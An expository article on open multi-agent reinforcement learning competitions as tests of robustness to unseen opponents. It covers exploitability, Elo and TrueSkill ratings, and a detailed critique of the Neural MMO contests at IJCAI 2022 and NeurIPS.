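# Open competitions as tests of robustness to unseen opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

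## What open competitions test and the three main formats

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, or agents, learn to act in a shared environment, such as a card game, a simulated football pitch or a virtual world with a hundred inhabitants. Researchers in the field regularly hold open competitions, to which anyone may submit an agent. The organisers play the submissions against one another, or against opponents they built themselves, and publish a ranking. Such competitions began before the field did, and around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited other researchers to submit strategies for a repeated game and played them all against each other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, count such competitions as tests of generalisation, since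 a submitted agent has to cope with agents that other people wrote.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Formally, it is a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each available action. A person can write a policy by hand, but in reinforcement learning an algorithm finds it by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward (for instance, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This requires a great many games against opponents. Self-play supplies these opponents easily by having the policy play current or earlier copies of itself, so it always has opponents of roughly its own strength.

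### Why a high training score can mislead

From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. A penalty taker who has only faced a goalkeeper who dives left will learn to shoot right, which works every time against that goalkeeper but may fail against another. Leibo and colleagues argue that a policy that works against a fixed set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change.

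How large is the effect? Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a neat way to measure it. They trained pairs of agents at laser tag, a game on a small grid in which an agent scores by hitting the other with a beam. They repeated the training several times and changed nothing except the random seed, then swapped partners between the runs. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reward of pairs that learned together and $\bar{O}$ the average reward of the swapped pairs, the proportional loss is

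$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

When agents played laser tag with unfamiliar partners, their reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03 on the smallest map, a loss of 34.2%, and by 71.7% on the largest. This was about as mild as such a test can be, since the partners had been trained with the same algorithm, in the same game and with the same settings. The reward adds up both players' points, so the loss measures the drop in their combined score, not who wins. In two other games, which involved gathering apples and finding a path, the losses were 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because players in those games don't need to react to each other much. Training against a mixture of policies reduced the laser-tag losses to between 5.5% and 15.0%.

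Self-play can also hide the problem from the person running it. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other at a simple game of painting tiles. After 8,000 games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%, far worse than a second random player would have done. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout the collapse, because two agents that get worse together can remain evenly matched. When Singh replaced the partner with the random player in a fifth of the training games, the agent's win rate against the random player recovered to an average of 77.1% over ten runs. It is plausible that the win rate against a training partner can miss such a collapse, but this is weak evidence. The game is very simple, the collapse happened in a single run, and the test of the remedy is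 partly circular because the random player had become one of the training opponents.

Not every game leads policies to overfit to the agents they trained with. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that, in one cooperative environment with drones and observers, agents that each learned independently picked up general coordination and coped with teammates they had never met. Researchers therefore need to check for this overfitting in each game.

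### Average play, new opponents and the worst case

The question "How good is this policy?" can mean at least three different things, which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. Suppose the opponent pool, the set of policies from which a competition draws opponents, consists of ten players who always choose rock. A policy that always chooses paper has a perfect average against this pool but loses every game to a newcomer who plays scissors. A policy that chooses each move with probability one third only breaks even on average against the rock players, but it does the same against the newcomer and any other opponent.

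Most leaderboards report each agent's average result against the pool. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) warns that such results give only a relative ranking, and that the order can depend on which agents are in the pool.

A method that performs better against opponents in the pool can perform worse against opponents outside it. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), language models wrote and revised game strategies against five training opponents, and the resulting strategies were then tested against five held-out ones. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but the logic of the test is the same. One method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78.0% of its games against the training opponents and 34.2% against the held-out ones. Another, FAMOU, won 74.3% and 61.7%. ShinkaEvolve's 3.7-point lead against the training opponents is small relative to the spread in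 FAMOU's own results, so it may not be reliable. Its deficit against the held-out opponents is much larger, at 27.5 points.

The worst case has its own measure, exploitability: how much a policy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $v^*$ be what perfect play guarantees and let $b(\pi)$ be the best response to policy $\pi$, that is, the opponent that holds $\pi$ to its lowest expected result. The shortfall is

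$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always choosing paper has a shortfall of 1, the maximum, and choosing at random has a shortfall of 0. Nobody can compute the shortfall exactly for a large game such as two-player no-limit poker, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore approximate it. They freeze the policy being tested, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and train an opponent solely to beat that policy. In two small games where the exact shortfall is known, the trained opponents found between 85% and nearly 100% of it. In larger games the method gives only a lower bound, since a stronger opponent might beat the policy by more.

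An agent that performs well on average can still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. They beat it in more than 97% of games, and training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The same opponents lose to human amateurs. Exploitability alone is a coarse measure of skill, however. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that one clever line of play can defeat is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

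An open competition directly measures a policy's average performance against its own pool of opponents. It also gives some evidence about performance against opponents outside the pool, though how much depends on the competition's design. It normally gives very little evidence about worst-case performance, because entrants build policies to beat the field as a whole and seldom have a rival's frozen policy to train against.

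### What "unseen" requires

An unseen opponent is one whose policy the developer could not train or test against while working on the evaluated policy. Laboratory studies often meet this definition only in a narrow sense. For one of its games, *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used six hand-written training opponents, each defined by two parameters, and randomly sampled six more parameter settings for the unseen set. The unseen opponents therefore came from a family that the researchers had defined themselves. Leibo and colleagues go further by training populations of co-players purely for testing, much as image-recognition researchers hold back test images, but one team's methods still produced all of the co-players.

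Strangers' entries are harder to anticipate. Their authors may use a different algorithm, or none, and may have thought of a trick that the developer would never have come up with. (Organisers who hand every entrant the same starter code probably lose some of this variety.)

Repeated matches between the same entrants make a competition a weaker test of robustness to unseen opponents. In the 2022 competition on Neural MMO, a simulated world modelled on online role-playing games, the organisers ran weekly matches between participants' latest qualifying submissions and provided a viewer for replaying episodes and studying movements and individual fights. An entrant who lost to a team could study the replay, revise the policy and try again a week later. By the final, the entrant had tested against many of the rivals several times, so those rivals no longer met the definition of unseen opponents.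 They were still partly unfamiliar, because the entrant never had their code and they kept changing too. A stricter format uses frozen entries, which nobody can change once the final evaluation begins, and plays them against policies they have not faced before.

### Three formats

*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023), written by the organisers of that competition, sorts existing reinforcement-learning competitions into three classes.

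In a *player versus environment* (PvE) competition, the organisers fix what every entry will face. One example is a contest on NetHack, a single-player dungeon game, where each entry plays without rival entries in its world. PvE can also include opponents, as long as the organisers supply them. In the Neural MMO version, each entry faced fifteen built-in teams in stages of rising difficulty, called a PvE ladder.

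In a *two-sided match*, one agent or team plays against another participant's. Google Research Football, a simulated football game, is an example. If the sides are equally strong and there are no draws, each wins half the time.

A *free-for-all* puts three or more rivals into the same environment. In Neural MMO, sixteen participants' teams of eight agents each shared one map. If all sixteen teams were equally strong, each would finish first in 1/16 of matches, or 6.25%. Finishing first in 30% of matches would be poor in a two-sided contest, but here it is nearly five times the chance rate. It therefore helps to report this share under its own name, the Top 1 Ratio, along with the number of teams.

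The classification combines two distinctions, who built the opponents (the organisers or other participants) and how many sides share a match. The abbreviation PvP, player versus player, covers every format in which other participants built the opponents. Neural MMO's PvE stages had sixteen teams on the map, as its free-for-all did, and differed only in who built the other fifteen. The two tracks can therefore be compared to see how results change with the source of the opponents while the number of sides stays the same.

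Luck in the draw has more ways to affect the result when a match has many sides. Forty entries make 780 possible pairs, and an organiser can play every pair many times. The same forty make about 63 billion possible line-ups of sixteen, so a free-for-all competition can sample only a tiny fraction of them. The result can also depend on which teams start near each other, since two aggressive neighbours may ruin each other's chances and let a timid team win. Chen and colleagues regard this variety as an attraction of the format, and it may be one for testing robustness.

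### Accuracy and participation

Evaluation accuracy has two components. Repeatability is whether running the same entries again would give the same ranking. Validity is whether the ranking predicts performance against opponents outside the pool. Playing more matches improves only repeatability. If sixteen equal teams play only ten matches, any given team has a 52% chance of never finishing first, so a ranking by first places mostly reflects luck. A million games against one built-in opponent would give a stable estimate of performance against that opponent, but not against others.

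Participation is the number and variety of working entries. Variety matters because a hundred lightly edited copies of the organisers' baseline are nearly equivalent to a single entry for testing purposes. In PvP formats, participation also affects validity because the entrants are the test set.

Organisers have long suspected that accurate evaluation and wide participation conflict. Fixed opponents give fast scores that are comparable from week to week, but entrants can learn the opponents' habits. Live opponents bring novelty but make scores noisier, because the opposition changes whenever somebody uploads a new version. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of track to get accurate evaluation and more participants. Their PvE track returned a result within about ten minutes, while the free-for-all needed so much computation that they ran it weekly. Their reasons for using both do not fit a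 simple trade-off between accuracy and participation. They say that the fixed stages attract people by offering milestones a beginner can reach, and that the live matches test robustness better and give entrants a lasting incentive to improve. Whether accuracy and participation conflict is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether accuracy means repeatability or validity.

### From match results to a ranking

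In live matches, entries do not all meet the same opponents, so their average scores are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues give the example of one model that scores highly against weak opponents and poorly against strong ones, and another that does fairly well against everybody. The two models' average scores may be nearly the same. Rating systems try to correct for the strength of the opposition.

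The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

$E_A$ is player A's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76, against a player rated 1400. After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ is a step size, often 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, the higher-rated player gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

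Elo does not record how uncertain a rating is, and it has no natural way to handle more than two sides. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes a system built at Microsoft Research for online console games that addresses both problems. TrueSkill gives each player a mean $\mu$, the best guess of skill, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty of that guess. A match between two players works as follows.

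1. A newcomer starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$, about 8.33, which amounts to admitting that almost any skill is possible.
2. The model assumes that each player's performance in a match is skill plus random noise, and that the better performance wins. The noise has a standard deviation $\beta$ of about 4.17.
3. After the match the system applies Bayes' rule: skill levels that make the observed result likely gain weight, and the others lose it.
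4. It summarises the outcome as a new mean and a new uncertainty, and these are the starting point for the next match.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the update for a winner $i$ and a loser $j$ when draws cannot happen:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\, v(t), \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\, w(t)\right],$$

where $c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2$ and $t = (\mu_i - \mu_j)/c$. The loser's mean goes down by the corresponding amount, with $\sigma_j^2$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$. The correction $v(t)$ is the normal density at $t$ divided by the cumulative normal probability at $t$, and $w(t) = v(t)(v(t) + t)$. What matters is that $v$ is large when $t$ is negative, so an upset moves the ratings more than an expected result does.

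When two newcomers play, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and each uncertainty shrinks from 8.33 to 7.19. If a newcomer instead beats a veteran whose mean is also 25 but whose uncertainty is only 1.5, the newcomer's mean rises by 5.4 and the veteran's falls by less than 0.2, because there is already plenty of evidence about the veteran's skill. Leaderboards on Microsoft's service showed the cautious figure $\mu - 3\sigma$, which is 0 for a newcomer and about 7.6 after beating another newcomer, so reaching the top took both skill and enough games to reduce the uncertainty.

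When a match has many teams, TrueSkill models each team's performance as the sum of its members' performances and sorts the teams by finishing order. It then compares only neighbours in that order, so the first team outperformed the second and the second outperformed the third. A draw means that two neighbours' performances were within a small margin of each other. Sixteen teams therefore need 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The comparisons affect one another, because beating the second team counts for more if that team turns out to be very strong. The algorithm therefore passes estimates up and down the chain of comparisons until they stop changing, then updates each player's rating. Where one policy controls a whole team, as in Neural MMO, the organisers can rate the entry as a single player.

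TrueSkill's gain over Elo was modest in the original tests. Herbrich and colleagues used data from the shooter game Halo 2 to compare how well the two systems predicted the finishing order. In eight-player free-for-alls, TrueSkill got 30.8% of the order wrong, while Elo, which treated each match as a set of two-player games, got 32.1% wrong. Elo was marginally ahead in four-against-four matches, perhaps because most of them were capture-the-flag, where a team's performance is not simply the sum of its players' performances. TrueSkill had a clearer advantage in how quickly its ratings settled, which took about ten games for two top free-for-all players.

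Both systems place every player on a single line from weak to strong, so they cannot represent a cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Such a cycle is called an intransitivity. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, which gives a predicted score of one half for every pairing even though the true result is certain. They also describe a cycle among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to the wider set of programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. KataGo, its trained adversaries and the human amateurs form another such cycle.

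In a pool with cycles, an agent's rating depends on which other agents have entered. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent's Elo rating goes up if somebody adds many copies of an opponent it beats, even though the agent has not changed.

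## Neural MMO at IJCAI 2022: fixed opponents first, then a sixteen-team free-for-all

The two tracks of the 2022 Neural MMO competition, PvE and free-for-all, give some idea of whether success against fixed opponents carries over to unseen ones. The competition ran from April to July in conjunction with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). It was the second in a series, after a 2021 contest that *The Third Neural MMO Challenge* (Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) calls a smaller pilot. Two more followed at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023.

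### The game and its points

Sixteen teams of eight agents share a square map of 128 by 128 tiles. A program generates the maps, and entrants could not memorise the ones used in the evaluation because they did not know the random seed. Agents need food and water to stay alive. They can use melee, range or mage attacks against one another and against the scripted characters that roam the map. *The Neural-MMO Benchmark*, Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues' proposal for the 2021 pilot (the posted copy is dated 2023), describes the planned trade-offs. A melee attack kills a healthy agent outright but only works at close range. A mage attack does little damage but freezes its target for two steps, which gives the attacker time to close in or run away. Each point of damage also moves food and water from the victim to the attacker. An agent can therefore live partly by robbing others, and a policy trained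 only among peaceful foragers may cope badly with robbers.

One policy controls all eight agents of a team and sees what each of them sees. The teams start at random positions around the edge of the map. After 1,024 steps the match ends, and the team with the most points wins. The organisers call these points Achievement and award them for four tasks:

| Task | 4 points | 10 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
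| Explore | 32 metres | 64 metres | 127 metres |
| Forage | skill level 20 | skill level 35 | skill level 50 |
| Acquire equipment | level 1 | level 10 | level 20 |
| Defeat other players | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A team earns points only for the hardest level it completes in each task, so the maximum score is 84. One agent can complete a task for the whole team, and a second agent completing it adds no points. A team therefore benefits from sending one agent on a long walk while others gather or fight.

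Only one of the four tasks requires a team to defeat anyone. A team that is good at navigating, gathering and equipping itself can in principle earn 63 points without winning a fight. Opponents still affect that score, since they eat the food and kill explorers, but Achievement measures how well a policy handles the map as well as how well it handles other teams. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to opponents than a win in a purely competitive game would be.

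### From built-in teams to other entrants

Entrants could submit scripted policies, learned policies or mixtures of the two. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, accepted up to five successful submissions per team each day. Each policy could use up to 600 milliseconds of processor time per step and 500 megabytes of storage, but entrants could use any amount of computing power for training.

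A new submission first played against fifteen built-in teams, in stages of rising difficulty:

1. Stage 1 used three scripted policies. One attacks nearby agents, one gathers resources and flees from fights, and one moves at random. Their code was public, so entrants could train directly against them.
2. Stage 2 used policies that the organisers had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each of the eight agents saw only its own surroundings and decided for itself. The organisers reckon that learned entries took about a week to beat these teams.
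3. Stage 3 used a single network that took in what all eight agents saw and chose all eight actions together. The organisers trained it by self-play against fifteen teams controlled by the same policy and used Achievement as the basis of the reward.

The organisers kept the stage 2 and 3 networks private during the contest, so entrants could test against them but not train on them. An entry moved up a stage by winning a set share of its matches.

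A bonus stage used opponents designed by three participating teams, "here", "doubleZ" and "master_kong_kong". AIcrowd said the aim was to make entries more robust by exposing them to more varied built-in policies. The first entrant to win every match would receive $1,500. If nobody did, the designers would split the money, which gave them an incentive to make their opponents hard to beat.

Any submission that scored 25 points in stage 1, the equivalent of one hard task plus one easy one, qualified for the PvP track. The threshold kept out broken entries and agents that wandered aimlessly, but it was far below mastery of the game.

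PvP matches began on 5 May, three weeks after the first PvE evaluations. Once a week, the organisers took each entrant's newest qualifying policy and filled each match with sixteen policies drawn at random. For the 2021 pilot, AIcrowd had announced that it would match agents of similar estimated skill once there were enough of them. Matching by skill avoids one-sided matches, so each match gives more information about how similar entries rank. Random draws produce some one-sided matches, but they suit a test of robustness better because every entry meets the whole range of opponents.

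Submissions closed on 30 June, and the final ran over the following two weeks with frozen entries. Each entry played about 1,000 matches. If all 48 teams that passed the first qualifier took part, the final consisted of about 3,000 matches, and any two entries met in about 320 of them. No entry's rank therefore depended on whether it happened to meet a particular rival.

AIcrowd announced an update after finding minor bugs in how the game calculated attacks, so the PvE opponents were not completely fixed. The change may have been small, but scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

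### Ten matches or a thousand

Each PvE evaluation consisted of only ten matches. Chen and colleagues considered ranking entries by mean Achievement but used the Top 1 Ratio instead because, with sixteen teams on the map, the mean of ten matches varies too much. If Achievement had a standard deviation of 20 points from match to match (an invented but plausible figure), the mean of ten matches would have a standard error of over 6 points.

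This change makes the measure fairer on barren maps, where every team's low score drags down the mean but one team still finishes first. The Top 1 Ratio is also easy to interpret, since a ratio near 1 means the entry is clearly stronger than the built-in teams. However, it doesn't address the small number of matches, and it ignores the margin of victory.

How much can ten matches establish? Suppose an entry wins all ten, and let $p$ be the share it would win in the long run. If the matches are independent, the probability of ten wins is $p^{10}$. The lowest $p$ that still makes a perfect result at least 5% likely satisfies

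$$p^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74.$$

An entry with a perfect score could therefore have a true win rate as low as about 74%, the one-sided 95% confidence bound. To raise that bound to a 95% win rate, an entry would have to win 59 matches in a row.

Scores below 1 are even less informative. AIcrowd advertised that its supplied learning baseline could reach a ratio of 0.5 after two days of training and 0.8 after four. Eight wins in ten matches are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 49% to 96% (90% interval). The baseline probably did improve between day two and day four, but ten matches at each point were too few to show it.

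Repeated submissions made a lucky perfect score more likely. AIcrowd offered a cash award to the first participant to reach a ratio of 1 in each stage. An entrant whose policy won 74% of its matches on average had a 5% chance of winning all ten in any one attempt. With five attempts a day, the chance of at least one perfect result in three days was about 54%, even if the policy never changed. This calculation does not show whether anyone won the award this way. Another weakness of the PvE rankings was that AIcrowd broke ties in favor of the earlier submission.

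All this is tolerable in a stage that only decides who may enter the next one, because an entry that qualifies by luck will lose there, and one that fails by bad luck can be resubmitted the next day.

In PvP, entries faced different opponents, so luck in the draw could affect their ranking. The organisers gave the example of two models with similar averages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose model A does well only against weak opponents, averaging 70 points in weak fields and 30 in strong ones, while the steadier model B averages 50 in both. If weak and strong fields are equally common, both models average 50. But if A happens to draw weak fields 60% of the time, its average rises to 54 and it overtakes B.

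TrueSkill reduces this problem because A's wins over weak teams barely raise its rating, while B gains much more when it finishes above strong ones. But the leaderboard still shows only one number per entry, which hides how heavily A's results depend on which opponents it faces. The correction also matters less as the number of random draws grows, because over 1,000 matches every entry meets nearly the same mix of opponents and the plain mean becomes a reasonable measure again.

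The organisers seem to have relied on this in the final. Chen and colleagues describe TrueSkill as the measure for PvP, but AIcrowd's rules used it only for the first stage, in which each entry played 1,000 matches. The top sixteen then played 1,000 more, and their average Achievement decided the final order. Since a match holds exactly sixteen teams, the finalists presumably all played in every match and faced the same field, so the objection about models A and B does not apply.

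Average Achievement and finishing order reward different things. For example, a team that scored 73 points in every match would have a higher average than a team that scored 84 in six matches out of ten and 46 in the other four, which would average 68.8. But the second team would finish ahead of the first 60% of the time, so TrueSkill would favour it. More matches would not settle which team is better, because that depends on whether the organisers want to reward wins or points. They chose points for the places that carried the main prizes.

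### How the entries did

Entrants made 1,679 submissions. Chen and colleagues report that 48 teams passed the first qualifier, 20 won at least some games in stage 2, and 16 qualified for stage 3. Seven teams won at least some games in stage 3, and the organisers judged six of them convincingly better than the best built-in policy.

Winning "at least some games" does not require a strong policy. A policy exactly as strong as the fifteen built-in teams would have a 48% chance of winning at least one of ten matches, and a 96% chance over the five ten-match attempts allowed each day. The counts of 20 and 7 therefore probably include some teams that were no better than the built-in ones. The count of six is more informative, although Chen and colleagues do not define "convincingly".

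The paper also says that the best policies fully accomplished the task, which is generous. Four entries whose play it compares in detail scored close to 68.79 points out of 84. A team would average that score if it completed three tasks at the hard level in every match and usually only the easy level of the fourth. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, saying there was still considerable room for improvement.

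The four entries reached that score in different ways. For example, "zhangzhang" defeated many other players but acquired poor equipment, while "kongkong" did very well at foraging and equipment. The top five submissions also moved in clearly different ways. The entry "here" explored in straight lines to cover distance, while "DoubleZ" headed for the middle of the map, where stronger scripted characters allowed it to upgrade its equipment quickly. An entrant therefore had to prepare for several kinds of rival at once. Equal scores on different tasks do not establish that these styles formed cycles, such as raiders beating gatherers but losing to another style.

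#### Scripted and learned policies

Chen and colleagues tracked the best scores of scripted and learned entries over time in each of the three PvE stages. Scripted entries were quicker to get working, but learned ones caught up, and did so sooner in the harder stages. By the end, the best scripted scores had almost levelled off in stages 1 and 2 but were still rising in stage 3. The best learned scores were still rising in all three.

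The organisers infer that scripted methods scale less well than learned ones against complex opponents. They may be right, but the curves are weak evidence because each follows whichever entry was best at the time, so one strong team can change its shape. The organisers also gave every team a working learning baseline partway through the contest, which presumably explains some of the rise in the learned scores. Scripted and learned entries finished roughly even, with two each in the top five alongside one hybrid, according to Chen and colleagues' shorter account.

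#### From fixed opponents to live ones

Some participants ranked high in PvE stage 1 or 2 but could not keep their advantage in PvP. The organisers take this as a sign of overfitting to the training domain. Tuning a policy to beat three public scripts would be expected to produce this result, but other explanations fit too. Stage 1 was easy, so many good entries may have scored at or near the maximum. Submission time broke ties, so some entries may have ranked near the top only because they were early. The PvP field also contained stronger teams than the scripts, so a mediocre policy could lose its place there without having overfitted.

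Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing entries that were equally strong overall but had trained against different opponents. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how many entrants fell or how far.

Stage 3 matched PvP better. Its top five scores were similar to those in the last PvP stage, and the organisers conclude that the PvE track let participants evaluate their submissions quickly. This would be valuable, since a PvE evaluation needs ten matches and a PvP final needs thousands. But similar scores only mean that the two fields were about equally hard for the leaders, not that the same entrants led in the same order. Before recommending stage 3 as a substitute for PvP, one would want to know how well the two rankings correlate across more than five entries.

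The winner, "Passerby", also behaved differently depending on its opponents, exploring much more of the map against weaker built-in teams than against the stage 3 teams. The organisers see this as a sign that the game can help researchers study robustness. The policy may have learned to be careful around dangerous opponents, or its agents may have died sooner and so covered less of the map. The paths look similar in either case.

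### Participation

The organisers compared their contest with eleven others on AIcrowd by the share of registrants who submitted anything. Two of their published percentages are slightly off (MineRL BASALT's should be 4.8%, not 4.0%, and their own contest's should be 20.6%, not 20.5%), so the rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Competition | Signed up | Submitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
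| Neural MMO, IJCAI 2022 | 540 | 111 | 20.6% |
| Learn to Move, 2019 | 364 | 71 | 19.5% |
| Unity Obstacle Tower | 637 | 95 | 14.9% |
| MineRL Diamond, 2021 | 511 | 65 | 12.7% |
| AWS DeepRacer, 2021 | 337 | 41 | 12.2% |
| Procgen, 2020 | 711 | 85 | 12.0% |
| Learn-to-Race | 476 | 53 | 11.1% |
| NetHack, 2021 | 584 | 46 | 7.9% |
| Flatland 3 | 328 | 24 | 7.3% |
| Flatland | 1,090 | 65 | 6.0% |
| MineRL BASALT, 2021 | 353 | 17 | 4.8% |
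| MineRL, 2019 | 1,124 | 41 | 3.6% |

Of the twelve contests, Neural MMO had the most submitters and the highest share of sign-ups that led to a submission. In the other eleven combined, 603 of 6,515 sign-ups (9.3%) led to a submission, less than half the Neural MMO rate. Neural MMO's turnout is notable because the game has complicated observations and actions, and there was no single-agent track to practise on.

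The table doesn't show whether combining PvE and PvP explains Neural MMO's high rate. Learn to Move, a simulated walking contest in which entrants did not play each other, had almost the same rate, and the gap of 1.1 percentage points is well within chance. MineRL, which is also PvE, comes last, so contests with fixed tasks appear at both ends of the list. This suggests that other factors matter a great deal. The rate also depends on how many people sign up without seriously intending to compete. MineRL in 2019 attracted twice as many sign-ups as Neural MMO, and perhaps many of those people were only curious.

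The organisers' data point to one of these other things, the tools they released. The best stage 1 score to date jumped three times, and the jumps coincided with the release of the starter kit, the learning baseline and the replay viewer. With the starter kit, a newcomer could make a first submission within 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues reasonably say that the tools were useful or at least motivational. The jumps reflect the quality of the best entry, not the number of entrants, but tools that visibly helped the leaders probably also helped beginners get something working.

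The competition also offered incentives that had little to do with its format. The sixteen best PvP teams received money, the 64 best received certificates, and every fortnight the top three teams on the highest PvE stage received certificates too. AIcrowd also announced an award called "Sore Feet" for the team that explored the most. Nobody seems to have run a clean test of the two-track design, which would require running the same game with the same tools and prizes, once with PvP alone and once with both tracks.

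### Earlier free-for-alls

On 3 June 2018, eight entrants competed in a free-for-all of *Pommerman*, a Bomberman-like game, with four rival agents on each board (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018). Chen and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, the 2021 Neural MMO challenge was the first competition with a free-for-all mode, but the *Pommerman* competition came earlier. Julian Togelius is an author of both papers.

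*ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) describes still earlier contests, held in 2016 and 2017, in which bots fought each other in the shooter game Doom, seeing only what a human player would see on the screen. Every bot played for itself, and most were trained with reinforcement learning. In 2016 a game could hold only eight bots and one of the two tracks had nine entries, so the organisers left out one bot at a time. In 2017 they raised the limit to sixteen and put all the bots into one game.

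The 2016 contest also showed how much trouble an unfamiliar opponent can cause. One bot, Arnold, was programmed to crouch all the time. None of the bots could aim up or down, and the organisers suspect that the others had never met a crouching player in training. On three maps that no bot had seen before, Arnold died 5 times, while the other six died between 77 and 156 times each. Holding down one key had made Arnold very hard to kill, though it came second because the winner killed far more opponents. The organisers banned crouching in 2017 on the grounds that it gave an enormous advantage and was so easy to program. But the ban also removed a real test of robustness, since the other bots had struggled against a behaviour they had apparently not met in training.

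Suarez and colleagues make a narrower claim that may well hold. In their proposal for the pilot, they mention that Pommerman supported four independent agents, and they present Neural MMO as new in its scale, with hundreds of agents and any number of teams. Sixteen teams of eight is a much larger free-for-all than either predecessor. The 2022 organisers' claim to be the first with a two-track system is doubtful too, because entries in the 2021 pilot already faced scripted bots in one stage and other participants in the next. The 2022 competition was new in giving the fixed opponents their own track, with harder stages, a leaderboard and prizes.

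### How unseen were the opponents?

Chen and colleagues describe the contest as a test against opponents not seen during training. Entrants could not train on their rivals' policies, but they could revise their own after seeing the results of each week's matches, and there was time for eight or nine rounds between 5 May and 30 June.

The rules for the series allowed this. The proposals for the contests before and after IJCAI 2022 both let participants adjust their algorithm, training scheme and reward in response to "aggregate observations of other agents", but banned hard-coded attacks on a particular submission and hard-coded truces. An entrant who noticed that most rivals avoided the centre of the map could therefore train a policy to exploit that habit.

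The bonus stage made some rivals even more familiar. Three of the top five teams whose movements Chen and colleagues analysed had designed its opponents, so anybody who reached the stage could test against agents built by leading competitors several times a day. These agents may have differed from the designers' own PvP entries, but they probably shared some of their behaviour.

Some opponents in the final were more familiar than others. A team that had stopped revising its policy in May was familiar to its rivals by July, but a team that rewrote its policy in the last week of June gave them a new opponent. An entrant could also hold a policy back until the deadline so that nobody met it before the final. The final therefore tested robustness to a mixture of familiar, partly familiar and new opponents, in proportions that can't be determined without a record of which entries changed and by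 how much. A stricter design would have kept a few policies out of the weekly rounds, added them to the final, and compared how the entries fared against them and against the opponents from the weekly rounds.

After the contest, the organisers released a pool of 20 submitted policies so that other researchers could test against them. The pool includes scripted and learned policies, some aggressive and some cautious, whose authors worked independently of the researchers who later use them. They are strictly unseen opponents for a new policy as long as its developer doesn't use them before the final evaluation. If the developer trains against the pool or checks every new version against it, the 20 policies become fixed opponents like those in the PvE stages.

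## Neural MMO at NeurIPS 2022 and 2023: do rankings carry over to new opponents?

The IJCAI contest did not clearly show how well entrants kept their rank when they faced other participants' entries instead of the organisers' opponents. The next two Neural MMO contests, at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, provide more evidence, though at first sight their results disagree. Most entrants' ranks changed from track to track in 2022, whereas the top five teams in 2023 finished in the same order in both evaluations.

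### A score that depends on the other teams

The 2022 contest kept the sixteen teams of eight and the two tracks but changed the scoring. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a score with two parts. A team gets half a point for each rival agent on which it lands the final blow. It also gets survival points based on how long its last member lives. The longest-lived team gets 10, the next seven get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the remaining eight get none. Survival points therefore average 2 per team in every match, however strong the field is.

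A high score in the 2022 competition is better evidence that a policy copes with opponents than a high score at IJCAI, where a team could earn three quarters of the available points without winning a fight. In 2022 every point depended on how a team did against its rivals. The organisers also added a damaging fog that closed in by one tile every 16 steps from step 240. By step 1,024 it had advanced 49 tiles on a map 128 tiles wide, so teams had to stay near one another to survive for long.

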